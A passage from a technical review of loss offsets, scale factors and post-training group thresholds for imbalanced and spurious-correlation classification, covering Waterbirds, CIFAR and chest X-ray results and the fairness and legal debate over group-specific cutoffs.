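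A small model can't fit the rare examples separately, so if their loss has a high weight, the model has to find a rule that works for them too. A large model can memorise them and use the background for everything else. Sagawa and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the groups were equal in size, or when the spurious feature carried no information.

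### How the logits outgrow an offset

The mechanism is easiest to see with two training examples on a line. A rare example is at x = 1 and a common one at x = −1. With two classes, one score is enough, the rare class's logit minus the common one's:

f(x) = R(x + b)

The model predicts the rare class when f(x) is positive. The number b determines where the boundary is, and R determines how large the logits are. The distance from the boundary is 1 + b for the rare example and 1 − b for the common one. An offset in the loss demands an extra margin ι from the rare example, so the total loss is

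log[1 + exp(ι − R(1 + b))] + log[1 + exp(−R(1 − b))]

For a given R, the best b makes the two exponents equal, which gives

rare distance − common distance = ι/R

The offset is fixed, but the boundary's position depends on the offset's size relative to the logits. Once both examples are on the correct side, increasing R always reduces the loss, so no finite R minimizes it. As training increases R, ι/R approaches zero and the boundary returns to the middle. The effect of loss weights fades in the same way. When the loss on an example is small, log(1 + exp(z)) is close to exp(z), so multiplying the loss by ω is nearly the same as adding a fixed offset of log ω to z.

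Unlike an additive offset, a scale factor Δ multiplies the logit, so its effect grows with the logit. If the rare example's loss is log[1 + exp(−ΔR(1 + b))] with Δ = 1/3, its distance from the boundary approaches three times the common example's distance. The table gives the rare and common distances for an offset of log 6 (1.79), for this scale factor, and for both together.

| R | Offset | Scale factor | Both |
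|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90, 0.10 | 0.32, 1.68 | 1.01, 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.09, 0.91 | 1.42, 0.58 | 1.55, 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.01, 0.99 | 1.49, 0.51 | 1.51, 0.49 |
| Limit | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |

The boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes is the solution of an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier whose smallest distance to any training example is as large as possible. This solution depends on where the examples lie, not on their number or their weights in the loss. Earlier theorists had proved that gradient descent on the cross-entropy tends to this solution for linear models and separable data, which prompted Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formally explained why the effect of the weights fades, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

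### The theorem of Kini et al.

Kini and colleagues put weights, offsets and scale factors into one formula, the vector-scaling loss. For two classes, with y = 1 for the rare class and y = −1 for the common one, it is

ℓ(y, f(x)) = ω_y log[1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y y f(x))]

With more than two classes, it multiplies each logit by its class's Δ and adds an offset before the softmax. It reduces to the offset methods of the earlier sections when every Δ is 1, and to the class-dependent temperature loss when the offsets are 0. Ye and colleagues proposed that temperature loss in 2020 after noticing that a network's internal features for rare classes differ between training and test images, and they used scale factors to compensate. Kini and colleagues arrived at the same factors by asking which parameters still matter at the end of training.

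Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear model f(x) = wᵀh(x) on fixed features h(x). It assumes that the training set has two classes with at least one example each, that the model can separate them perfectly, and that all the ω's and Δ's are positive. The offsets can take any value. Let w_R be the weight vector with the lowest total loss among those of length at most R. As R grows without limit, the direction of w_R approaches the direction of the solution to

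minimise ‖w‖ subject to wᵀh(x_i) ≥ δ for rare examples and wᵀh(x_i) ≤ −1 for common ones, with δ = Δ₋/Δ₊

Here Δ₊ is the scale factor for the rare class and Δ₋ is the scale factor for the common class. This is a cost-sensitive SVM, in which the rare class's margin is δ times the common class's. It contains neither ω nor ι, and it becomes the ordinary SVM when δ = 1. Favouring the rare class requires giving it the smaller scale factor.

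The proof compares the SVM solution ŵ with any other direction. A weight vector of the same length in another direction leaves at least one example short of its required margin by some fraction ε. For large R, the loss on that one example exceeds the total loss of the SVM solution as soon as

exp(εR/‖ŵ‖) > 2n · (ω_max/ω_min) · exp(ι_max − ι_min)

where n is the number of examples. The weights and offsets are constants on the right, while the left side grows exponentially with R. For a training set the size of Waterbirds and ε = 0.1, R/‖ŵ‖ must exceed about 92 without offsets, and about 174 with offsets that range from −4.1 to 4.1. Offsets can delay the outcome, but they can't change it.

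The theorem describes the best weight vector of a given length, which an algorithm may not find. Kini and colleagues also analysed gradient descent with very small steps, using an exponential loss in place of the logarithmic one. The weight vector tends to the same direction, but its length grows only as the logarithm of training time. In the two-example case, R would be about 14 after a million units of training time, and an offset of log 6 would still leave the rare example slightly farther from the boundary, at 1.06 compared with 0.94. In real training, the offset's effect may therefore not come close to disappearing. Kini and colleagues note that rescaling the steps as the gradient shrinks makes convergence much faster.

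### Scale factors at the start of training

The first row of the table, where R = 1, shows a drawback of scale factors. The scale factor on its own puts the boundary much closer to the rare example, the opposite of what it does later. The reason is in the gradient. For a linear model, one example contributes

−ω_y Δ_y s(ι_y − Δ_y y f(x)) y h(x), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If every score starts at zero and there are no offsets, the size of this contribution is proportional to ω_y Δ_y. The scale factor then has exactly the same effect as a loss weight, and it is smaller for the rare class. With a factor of 1/3, each rare example initially counts a third as much as a common one.

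An offset counteracts this by making s(ι_y) larger for the rare class, and a negative offset can make it much smaller for the common class. In the table, the combined loss starts with the boundary in the middle and then moves it in the right direction. Kini and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a linear model on 30 artificial examples with 50 features. At first, offsets and loss weights gave a lower balanced error than scale factors, but later the scale factors did better. With the combined loss, the model stopped making training errors sooner than with scale factors alone and reached a low balanced error orders of magnitude faster.

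The corresponding test on a deep network is harder to interpret. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, a network trained with scale factors alone reached about 93% training accuracy after 200 epochs, and adding offsets raised this to 97%. After 300 epochs, the two losses gave nearly the same balanced test accuracy, as the theory predicts if the scale factors eventually dominate. But the offsets in this test used a tuning parameter of −0.5, and negative values lower the loss on rare classes. In the same paper, the best accuracy came from positive values, which slow the fitting of the training data. The test therefore shows that some offsets speed up training, but not that offsets chosen for accuracy do.

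### Scale factors for groups

The group version replaces the class in each parameter with the group g = (y, a):

ℓ(y, a, f(x)) = ω_g log[1 + exp(ι_g − Δ_g y f(x))]

As with the group offset, only training requires the attribute. Kini and colleagues prove their result for any set of positive scale factors, one per example if necessary, so it covers this case too. In the limit, the linear model satisfies

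y_i wᵀh(x_i) ≥ 1/Δ_g for every example i in group g

with the shortest possible w. Halving a group's scale factor doubles the margin that its examples require relative to the others.

The Waterbirds test used the rule Δ_g = (n_g/n_max)^0.3, where n_g is the size of group g and n_max is the size of the largest group. This gives 1 for landbirds on land, 0.70 for waterbirds on water, 0.41 for landbirds on water and 0.29 for waterbirds on land. In a linear model, waterbirds on land would need a margin about 3.5 times that of landbirds on land.

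They trained a pretrained ResNet50 for 300 epochs and tested the model from the last epoch. They also combined each loss with group DRO. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation across runs for the worst group.

| Loss | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.9 | 68.1 ± 2.2 |
| Group offsets | 84.2 | 70.1 ± 2.6 |
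| Group scale factors | 87.2 | 75.4 ± 2.2 |
| Both | 88.1 | 76.7 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 88.7 | 75.2 ± 2.1 |
| Group DRO, offsets | 88.7 | 74.3 ± 2.5 |
| Group DRO, scale factors | 90.3 | 79.9 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO, both | 90.2 | 78.9 ± 1.0 |

Scale factors raised worst-group accuracy by 7.3 points without group DRO and by 4.7 points with it, far more than chance differences between runs would explain. The effect of offsets is uncertain. They raised accuracy by 2.0 points when added to cross-entropy and by 1.3 points when added to scale factors, but did not raise it for either version of group DRO. These results match the theory for the end of training.

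But the experiment doesn't test the group offset from the previous section. Kini and colleagues chose their parameters by a rule of thumb and did not tune the exponent of 0.3. Their offsets were −1/Δ_g, a power of group size rather than a log-prior. The margin they added for waterbirds on land was at most 3.5, less than the 4.1 that the log-prior requires. The sign of their offsets is also unclear, because a negative offset in the two-class formula above would reduce the margin required of a rare group. The printed rule probably refers to the form with one logit per class.

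An offset can evidently be part of a successful method on Waterbirds if training can stop early. Liu and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on this dataset with log-prior group offsets, higher than with any loss in the table. Their result isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because they also used Group MixUp and chose their settings on validation images with group labels.

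### CIFAR results that do not follow the theory

Kini and colleagues tested the losses on the CIFAR datasets with a hundredfold class imbalance. The table shows accuracy in percent on balanced test data.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.94 | 62.69 | 38.82 | 39.49 |
| Offsets | 80.81 | 78.23 | 42.87 | 45.69 |
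| Scale factors | 79.55 | 73.26 | 42.57 | 44.12 |
| Both | 80.82 | 79.10 | 43.52 | 46.53 |

Offsets beat scale factors in every column, by up to 5 points. If the networks had been close to the limit in Theorem 1, offsets should have given about the same accuracy as plain cross-entropy. Kini and colleagues suggest that scale factors slow training so much that the networks still did not fit the data perfectly after 200 or 300 epochs. They also trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

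The combined loss beats offsets alone by 0.01 to 0.87 points, and part of that may be due to tuning. Kini and colleagues used the test set as their validation set, so they chose each loss's parameters on the same images they used to report results. The combined loss has two parameters to tune and includes the other two losses as special cases, so with a fine enough grid, its best result on those images can't be worse than either of the others.

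### A Gaussian model with a spurious feature

Theorem 1 describes the boundary that training approaches, but not how many errors that boundary makes on new data. To calculate errors, one has to assume something about the data. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, used a simplified version of Waterbirds. The class y and the attribute a are each 1 or −1, and an input with d dimensions is

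x = (y μ_c, a μ_s) + noise

The core part μ_c carries information about the class (the bird), and the spurious part μ_s about the attribute (the background). The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension. The common group, where a = y, has τ times as many training examples as the rare group, where a = −y. The total signal, R₊, is the sum of the squared lengths of μ_c and μ_s. R₋ is the difference between those squared lengths, which is zero when the background is as informative as the bird.

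For the combined loss, Behnia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-group error after unlimited training is at most

Q(c R₊/√d)

where c is a positive constant and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The bound approaches zero if the signal R₊ grows faster than √d. It holds for any imbalance τ, as long as the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. Each scale factor must be within a factor of two of the group's share of the data. The proof also imposes a condition on the offsets and weights, namely that ω exp(ι) must be proportional to 1/Δ². With this choice, the examples of the rare group together have as much influence on the first step of training as those of the common group. Behnia and colleagues can't say whether the condition is necessary or only makes the proof work.

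For offsets and weights without scale factors, they prove a lower bound. Whatever values one picks, the worst-group error is at least

Q( c R₊ √(n/d) · [1/τ + R₋/R₊ + c₁ √(log(n/δ)/R₊)] )

where δ is now the probability that the bound fails and c₁ is another constant. A large imbalance makes the first term in brackets small, and a strong spurious feature makes the second small. If both happen, the error can remain above a fixed level while the combined loss drives it to zero.

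Behnia and colleagues' numerical example of this contrast does not work, because it implies d^(−3/16) training examples in the rare group, which is less than one. The two bounds do differ as Behnia and colleagues describe in other cases, for example when n grows as d^0.3, R₊ as d^0.6 and τ as d^0.25, with equally strong core and spurious features. The number of examples in the rare group then grows slowly.

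To see what the scale factors do in this model, take 95 common and 5 rare training examples in 10,000 dimensions, with core and spurious signals of squared length 10. In so many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, and treating them as exactly perpendicular makes the cost-sensitive SVM easy to solve. The classifier can reach the required margin on an example by using the two shared signals, or by memorising the example through weight on its own noise. The table shows the classifier's weight on the background relative to the bird, and the resulting error rates on new data.

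| Training | Background relative to bird | Common-group error | Rare-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal margins | 88% | 4% | 46% |
| Rare margin 5 times larger | 53% | 13% | 36% |
| Rare margin 19 times larger | −8% | 36% | 33% |
| Equal margins, 5 examples per group | 0% | 38% | 38% |

Any additive offset eventually leads to equal margins, and the classifier then relies on the background almost as much as on the bird. Using the background helps with 95 examples and leaves only 5 to memorise. Larger margins for the rare group make those 5 harder to memorise, so the classifier shifts weight from the background to the bird. The third row follows the rule of Behnia and colleagues, with scale factors equal to the groups' shares. Compared with the second row, it lowers the worst-group error by less than a point but nearly triples the error on the common group.

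The last row shows subsampling, which discards common examples until the groups are equal in size. This ends the reliance on the background but leaves too little data to learn much about the birds. The trade-off is similar on real data. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on under 5% of the images did about as well as a small model trained on all of them, both on average and on the worst group. Kini and colleagues compared subsampling with the group version of the SVM on features from Waterbirds, keeping 56 images per group. Subsampling gave the lowest worst-group error, but its average error was more than three times that of the other methods. They expected better tuning of the SVM's margins could close the gap on the worst group.

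### Sharper bounds and the dimension assumption

The bounds of Behnia and colleagues show that scale factors can work, but not how the error depends on the factor one chooses. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators*, supply this for the same model. Their upper and lower bounds agree up to constants for any scale factors. When the core and spurious signals are equally strong, the error on a group of size n_g is roughly

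exp(−C α_g n_g R₊²/d), where α_g = (n_g/Δ_g²) / (n₊/Δ₊² + n₋/Δ₋²)

Here + and − stand for the common and rare groups. The α's always add up to one, so a smaller scale factor for the rare group raises its α and lowers the common group's. Lai and Muthukumar ran a simulation with 190 common and 10 rare examples. With equal scale factors, α_g n_g is 180.5 for the common group and 0.5 for the rare one. With factors equal to the groups' shares, it is 9.5 for both, so the rare group's exponent becomes 19 times larger and the common group's 19 times smaller. In the simulation, reducing the rare group's factor lowered the worst-group error until the factors matched the groups' shares. When it was reduced further, the common group had the higher error.

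Both papers assume that d is at least a constant times n² log(n/δ). This makes the noise vectors close enough to perpendicular that every training example ends up exactly at its required margin. No practical classifier comes near this condition. For the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, n² log n is about 195 million, while the last layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 inputs. Behnia and colleagues call the condition a technical requirement and conjecture that every example would still end up at its margin if d only exceeded a multiple of n log n. Lai and Muthukumar keep the n² condition and also need a stronger core signal. Their simulation is mildly encouraging because the errors followed the predicted pattern with 200 examples and 100,000 dimensions, which is below n² log n.

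### When training stops earlier

The argument against additive offsets assumes separable data, a linear model and training that continues until the logits are very large. The argument is weaker if any of these assumptions does not hold.

If the model can't separate the data, its weights settle at a finite size and offsets keep their effect. In Kini and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, log-prior offsets did well when there were too few features to fit all the examples. Loss weights also keep working, as Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar found for retraining only a network's last layer (*Thumb on the Scale*, 2025).

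With separable data, early stopping and regularisation have much the same effect. When Kini and colleagues added weight decay to a linear model, the length of the weight vector levelled off instead of growing. The final balanced error closely matched that of a model trained without weight decay and stopped when its weight vector reached the same length. If training ended early enough, offsets gave a lower balanced error than scale factors. In the two-example case, both techniques pick a row of the table instead of the limit. Lai and Muthukumar showed that a penalty on large weights changes only the constants in their bounds. This does not contradict the findings above, because they analysed a squared loss with rescaled targets, under which the scores do not grow indefinitely.

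If the effect of an offset depends on the size of the logits, it also depends on the number of epochs and the strength of weight decay, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton pointed out the same problem for loss weights. An offset of 4.1 could be far too large for a network with small logits and negligible for one with large logits. The LDAM loss avoids this problem because its normalisation keeps the logits bounded, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it as Cao and colleagues used it.

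Linearity is the hardest assumption to assess. Theorem 1 holds for fixed features, but a deep network learns its features during training. An offset that is strong in the first epochs could have a lasting effect on which features the network learns, even after its direct effect on the boundary has faded. Kini and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out feature learning. Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that loss weights have little lasting effect on ordinary convolutional networks, but they did not test offsets.

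Even within the linear theory, scale factors by class achieve less than Theorem 1 might suggest. Take an ordinary SVM with margin κ and an intercept, a constant added to every score. Lyu and colleagues show that requiring a margin δ times larger for the rare class only adds

κ(δ − 1)/(δ + 1)

to the intercept. With κ = 1 and δ = 3, this is the shift of 0.5 in the two-example table. One could train the ordinary SVM and add the same number to its scores afterwards. The offset that fades in the loss therefore works perfectly well after training, provided that one chooses its size to fit the final model.

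Group scale factors can require different margins from examples of the same class. In the Gaussian example, they changed how much the classifier relied on the background, which adding one constant to every score can't do.

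## Thresholds set for each group after training

Logits stop growing when training ends, so an offset added afterward keeps its full effect. Menon, Rawat and Kumar used this fact in their paper on large models and rare groups, which is separate from the paper on log-prior offsets. They argue that in certain settings a large network trained in the standard way has already learned most of what it needs to classify rare groups. They attribute the bias to the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits, and describe it as a regular shift in the logits of rare groups. If they are right, one can correct the output without changing the training.

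### Where the bias sits

The evidence that Menon and colleagues give is partly visual. When they plotted the internal features in two dimensions, images from the same group clustered together reasonably well, so the network had not lost the distinction between the groups. The logits of the groups also had similar distributions at different positions. They propose two repairs:

- **Classifier retraining.** Train the network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit that layer again with the groups balanced, for example by discarding examples from the common groups.
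- **Threshold correction.** Keep the whole network and predict the positive class when its score exceeds a threshold t_a(x) that depends on the attribute of the input.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) gave stronger evidence for the underlying claim in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had the matching background, then tested them on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

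| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% matching | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matching | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, and it misclassified most images in its worst group. Yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had learned the birds' visual features, but the background affected the logits more than those features did.

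Pretraining could explain this, since ImageNet contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier on the network's features identified the bottom picture almost as accurately as a network trained only on the bottom halves.

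They also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the bird's logits and the background's logits. This explains why a separate threshold for each background can work. For example, if the score is the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, a waterbird might add 3, a landbird subtract 3, a water background add 4 and a land background subtract 4.

| Group | Score | Prediction at threshold 0 | Score minus the background's share |
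|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 7 | waterbird | 3 |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | landbird (wrong) | 3 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | waterbird (wrong) | −3 |
| Landbird on land | −7 | landbird | −3 |

With a threshold of 4 on water and −4 on land, all four predictions are correct. Retraining the last layer can get the same result by giving the background features a weight of zero.

Real scores vary from image to image. If they spread around these values with a standard deviation of 3, the threshold of 0 misclassifies 63% of each rare group and 1% of each common one. The thresholds of 4 and −4 misclassify 16% of every group, which greatly lowers the worst-group error but raises the average error from 4% to 16% under the Waterbirds group shares. No choice of thresholds can get all four groups below 16%, because a threshold does not change the order of the scores among images with the same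 background. Reducing the worst-group error further requires a network that tells the birds apart better.

### Turning a threshold into an offset

With two classes, a threshold on the probability is an offset on the logit. Let p be the predicted probability of the positive class and s its logit minus the other class's logit. Since s = log(p/(1 − p)), and this function always increases with p,

p > t exactly when s − log(t/(1 − t)) > 0

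Using the threshold t is the same as adding −log(t/(1 − t)) to the positive class's logit and picking the class with the higher logit. This offset is zero at t = 50%.

Suppose a 10% threshold for "waterbird" works best on validation images with land backgrounds. The offset for land is then −log(0.10/0.90) = 2.20. An image on land with a waterbird probability of 15% has s = log(0.15/0.85) = −1.73. Adding the offset gives 0.46, so the prediction changes from landbird to waterbird. If the threshold on water is 70%, the offset there is −0.85. An image on water with a waterbird probability of 65% has s = 0.62. Adding the offset gives −0.23, so the prediction changes to landbird.

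The log-prior group offset is a special case, in which the group sizes fix the threshold at 1.6% on land and 85% on water. Menon and colleagues instead suggest choosing t_a(x) on a validation set. The search needs enough validation examples from each group, but it does not need calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident network only moves the best threshold to a different value. Each threshold affects only the groups that share its attribute value, so one can search for the land and water thresholds separately when the target is worst-group or group-balanced error.

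With more than two classes, each attribute value needs more than one offset. Ten classes require nine free offsets per attribute value, all estimated from the same limited validation data.

The training set is of little use for this search if the network fits it perfectly, because the usual threshold and a range of others around it then all classify every training image correctly. The error that the threshold should correct appears only on new images.

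### Why retraining needs new examples

Menon and colleagues report that correcting the output is competitive with methods that change the training. Retraining the last layer has the same difficulty with training data as the threshold search, and Kirichenko and colleagues criticise Menon's group for reusing training images at this step. Kirichenko and colleagues propose deep feature reweighting, which fits the new last layer to a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common.

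Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, measured how much this matters. They trained a network in the standard way and then retrained its last layer with group DRO, either on the same data or on a held-out 30% of the training set. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, they used MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is the presence of negation words such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

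| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.8 | 44.4 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Last layer retrained, same data | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Last layer retrained, separate data | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| Group DRO on the whole network | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |

On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, most of the gain depends on using new examples, and on CelebA nearly half of it does. On CivilComments, using new examples made only a one-point difference, less than the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image the network has memorised already has a low loss, so it contributes little to retraining. They add that its features may not resemble those of new images from its group. Lyu and colleagues found a similar distortion in the logits of training examples.

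The separate data can be scarce. Thirty percent of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 17 waterbirds on land. When Nguyen and colleagues used the same 30% to retrain the whole network with group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 79.8% on Waterbirds and 78.3% on CelebA, about 10 to 12 points lower than when they retrained only the last layer. A linear layer has less capacity to memorise a few rare examples. Average accuracy again fell, from 96.9% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 91.3% on CelebA.

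These results support the claim that standard training produces usable features for rare groups. They are less direct evidence for thresholds, because a retrained layer can change the weight of every feature, while a threshold can only move the boundary. A retrained layer is more practical in one respect, since it needs group labels only for retraining, while group thresholds need them for each new input.

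### Does a larger model help or harm?

Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger models did much worse on the worst group, but Menon and colleagues report that increasing model size could improve worst-group error once they corrected the model's output.

These findings are compatible because the experiments differ in training and in what they measure. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had higher worst-group error when the loss was weighted by group. With standard training, they found high worst-group error at every size. They did not correct the outputs afterwards, so their results cannot show whether the large models had learned useful features. Menon and colleagues do not dispute that a large model can do badly without correction.

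Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied standard training alone. They trained image and language models of many sizes until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly, and found no case where larger models clearly did worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Pretrained models also improved with size on MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size. This suggests that the benefit comes from the better features a larger model learns in pretraining, not from extra capacity itself.

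The effect of model size on worst-group accuracy also depends on how the classes are balanced. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. When the classes were suitably balanced, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted the training data perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable balancing method, larger models did no better or did worse, especially on CivilComments. When the team repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes, the benefit of size became much larger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, accuracy rose at every size but the trend with size stayed the same.

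The best way to balance the classes depends on the groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, when the rare class was given more weight or sampled more often, worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than with no balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think that the model overfits the small group within the rare class because it sees that group's few members repeatedly. Discarding examples of the common class worked well on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

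None of these later experiments applied group thresholds to models of different sizes. They support the weaker conclusion that larger models need not do worse on rare groups, and often do better if they are pretrained and the training or correction is appropriate. The evidence for the claim about thresholds and size still comes from Menon and colleagues.

### Thresholds for borrowers and patients

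Waterbirds was built so that the background shifts the scores, but it is less obvious that groups of people differ in this way. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, tested this on chest X-rays. They trained 117 classifiers, one for each combination of 13 findings (such as pneumonia or a fracture) and 9 pretrained image networks. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, chosen to catch 80% of the positive validation images.

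They compared each classifier's AUROC within each race group with its false alarm rate there. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks images, as the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. Shifting all of a group's scores by the same amount leaves the group's AUROC unchanged but changes its false alarm rate.

| Hospital dataset | Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | Models with a significant race difference in false alarms | Median difference in false alarms per 100 images without the finding |
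|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 |
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 |

The race group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings, as one would expect from a shift. The result held regardless of how the image network had been pretrained, even for a network with random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that hospitals could examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

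This supports the idea of a regular shift, but the evidence has limits. The tests could easily miss moderate differences in ranking, because in MIMIC-CXR an AUROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. Ranking did differ significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and no threshold can repair that. The classifiers were regularised linear models on fixed features, often trained on 100,000 images, so they were not the kind of network that fits its training data perfectly. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested no correction. They cite earlier work in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data, and the same could happen with any threshold that a hospital adopts from elsewhere.

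A lower threshold also creates work. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the thresholds for rare findings on chest X-rays without changing the scores. They set one threshold per finding for all patients, so this is a class offset, not a group offset. They chose each threshold to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of the alerts were correct.

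| Dataset and threshold | Rare findings missed | Missed in the worst sex group | Alerts for rare findings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, usual | 47% | 51% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR, new | 27% | 16% | 38.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, usual | 87% | 91% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, new | 74% | 80% | 19.3 |

On VinDr-CXR, the new thresholds increased the number of alerts about eightfold. Requiring 10% of alerts to be correct instead of 5% cut that number by more than half, to 18.2, while the share of missed findings rose only to 31%. These figures are very uncertain because the test set contains just 56 positive labels for rare findings. The worst group also appears to do better than the average, probably because only 49% of the test images have a usable record of the patient's sex, so many of the missed cases belong to neither group.

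*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) reports an experiment with separate thresholds for groups of people on two standard datasets. One has 30,000 credit card customers, grouped by sex and classified by whether they defaulted, and the other has 48,842 people from an income survey, grouped by race. For logistic regression on the credit data, separate thresholds raised balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 68.7%, and the lower of the figures for men and women rose from 59.2% to 68.3%. Generating artificial examples of defaulters, a popular alternative, gave 65.0% overall and 64.3% for the lower-scoring sex.

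However, the comparison does not show that separate thresholds were necessary. Only 22% of the customers defaulted, so the usual threshold was far too high to give good balanced accuracy for either sex, and the gap between the sexes was small to begin with. A single lower threshold for everyone might have given nearly the same gain, but the experiment did not include one. Separate thresholds can also make results worse for the worst group. With one of the seven model types on the income data, balanced accuracy for the worst race group fell from 55% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, even when the search was set to maximise it.

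The result also depends on what the thresholds are meant to equalise. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early-warning systems, each group's threshold is a quantile of that group's scores, so the same share of every group triggers a warning. Suppose 20% of one group and 5% of another are at risk, and 10% of each group triggers a warning. At least half of the at-risk people in the first group will then get no warning, however good the scores are. Thresholds chosen to reduce the worst group's error would not have this effect.

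### The objection to unequal cutoffs

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. This information may be missing or wrong, or the person may not want to reveal it. Even when the group is known, two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. For example, if an employer accepts applicants from one group at a predicted chance of success of at least 50% and applicants from another at 60%, an applicant with a score of 55% gets the job only if they belong to the first group.

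Whether this is unfair depends largely on what the score means. If a score of 55% corresponds to a 55% chance of success in both groups, the rule rejects one applicant and accepts another who is no more likely to succeed. If one group's scores are systematically too low, as those of Philips mammograms seemed to be, equal scores do not mean equal chances, and a shared cutoff treats similar people differently. We cannot distinguish these cases from a difference in error rates alone. The group offset moves the threshold even for a model whose probabilities are all correct, because it gives a rare group as much weight as a common one, a choice that needs separate justification when the classifier is applied to people.

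One apparent solution is to use the attribute only in training. The group offset in the loss does this, and the final model does not need the attribute to make predictions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) calls such a method a disparate learning process. It is meant to reduce impact disparity, where outcomes differ between groups, without treatment disparity, where a rule formally treats groups differently. The paper makes three criticisms of this approach.

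If other features fully reveal the attribute, the model can reconstruct it and still apply different standards to the groups, only less visibly. If they reveal it partly, the model favours people who resemble the typical member of the group it is meant to help. Their example is hiring, with hair length as an irrelevant feature correlated with gender. A model trained to hire more women without gender as an input can start to favour applicants with long hair. This helps men with long hair and does nothing for women with short hair, or even harms them. Such a model also generally loses more accuracy for a given reduction in impact disparity than a rule that uses the attribute openly. They conclude that transparent separate thresholds are a better way to change the outcome for a group.

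The last point concerns the share of people accepted from each group, not error rates, so it does not apply directly to worst-group error, but the argument about proxies does. In the earlier example of blurred bird photographs, the group offset in the loss led to the wrong prediction because the network could not tell which background an image had.

But Lipton and colleagues' argument is weaker when the attribute is a distraction that the model can learn to ignore. In Waterbirds, a network trained with the group offset can classify the bird by its own features, so it needs no proxy for the background and treats identical birds the same. The argument is most convincing when the attribute is tied to real differences in the features or outcomes, as sex and race often are in data about people. It also doesn't answer the practical objection, because an open rule still requires each person's group.

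### What the law allows

Explicit group thresholds are restricted in US employment. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, to forbid employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race norming, in which the US Employment Service had reported applicants' aptitude test results as percentiles within their own racial group.

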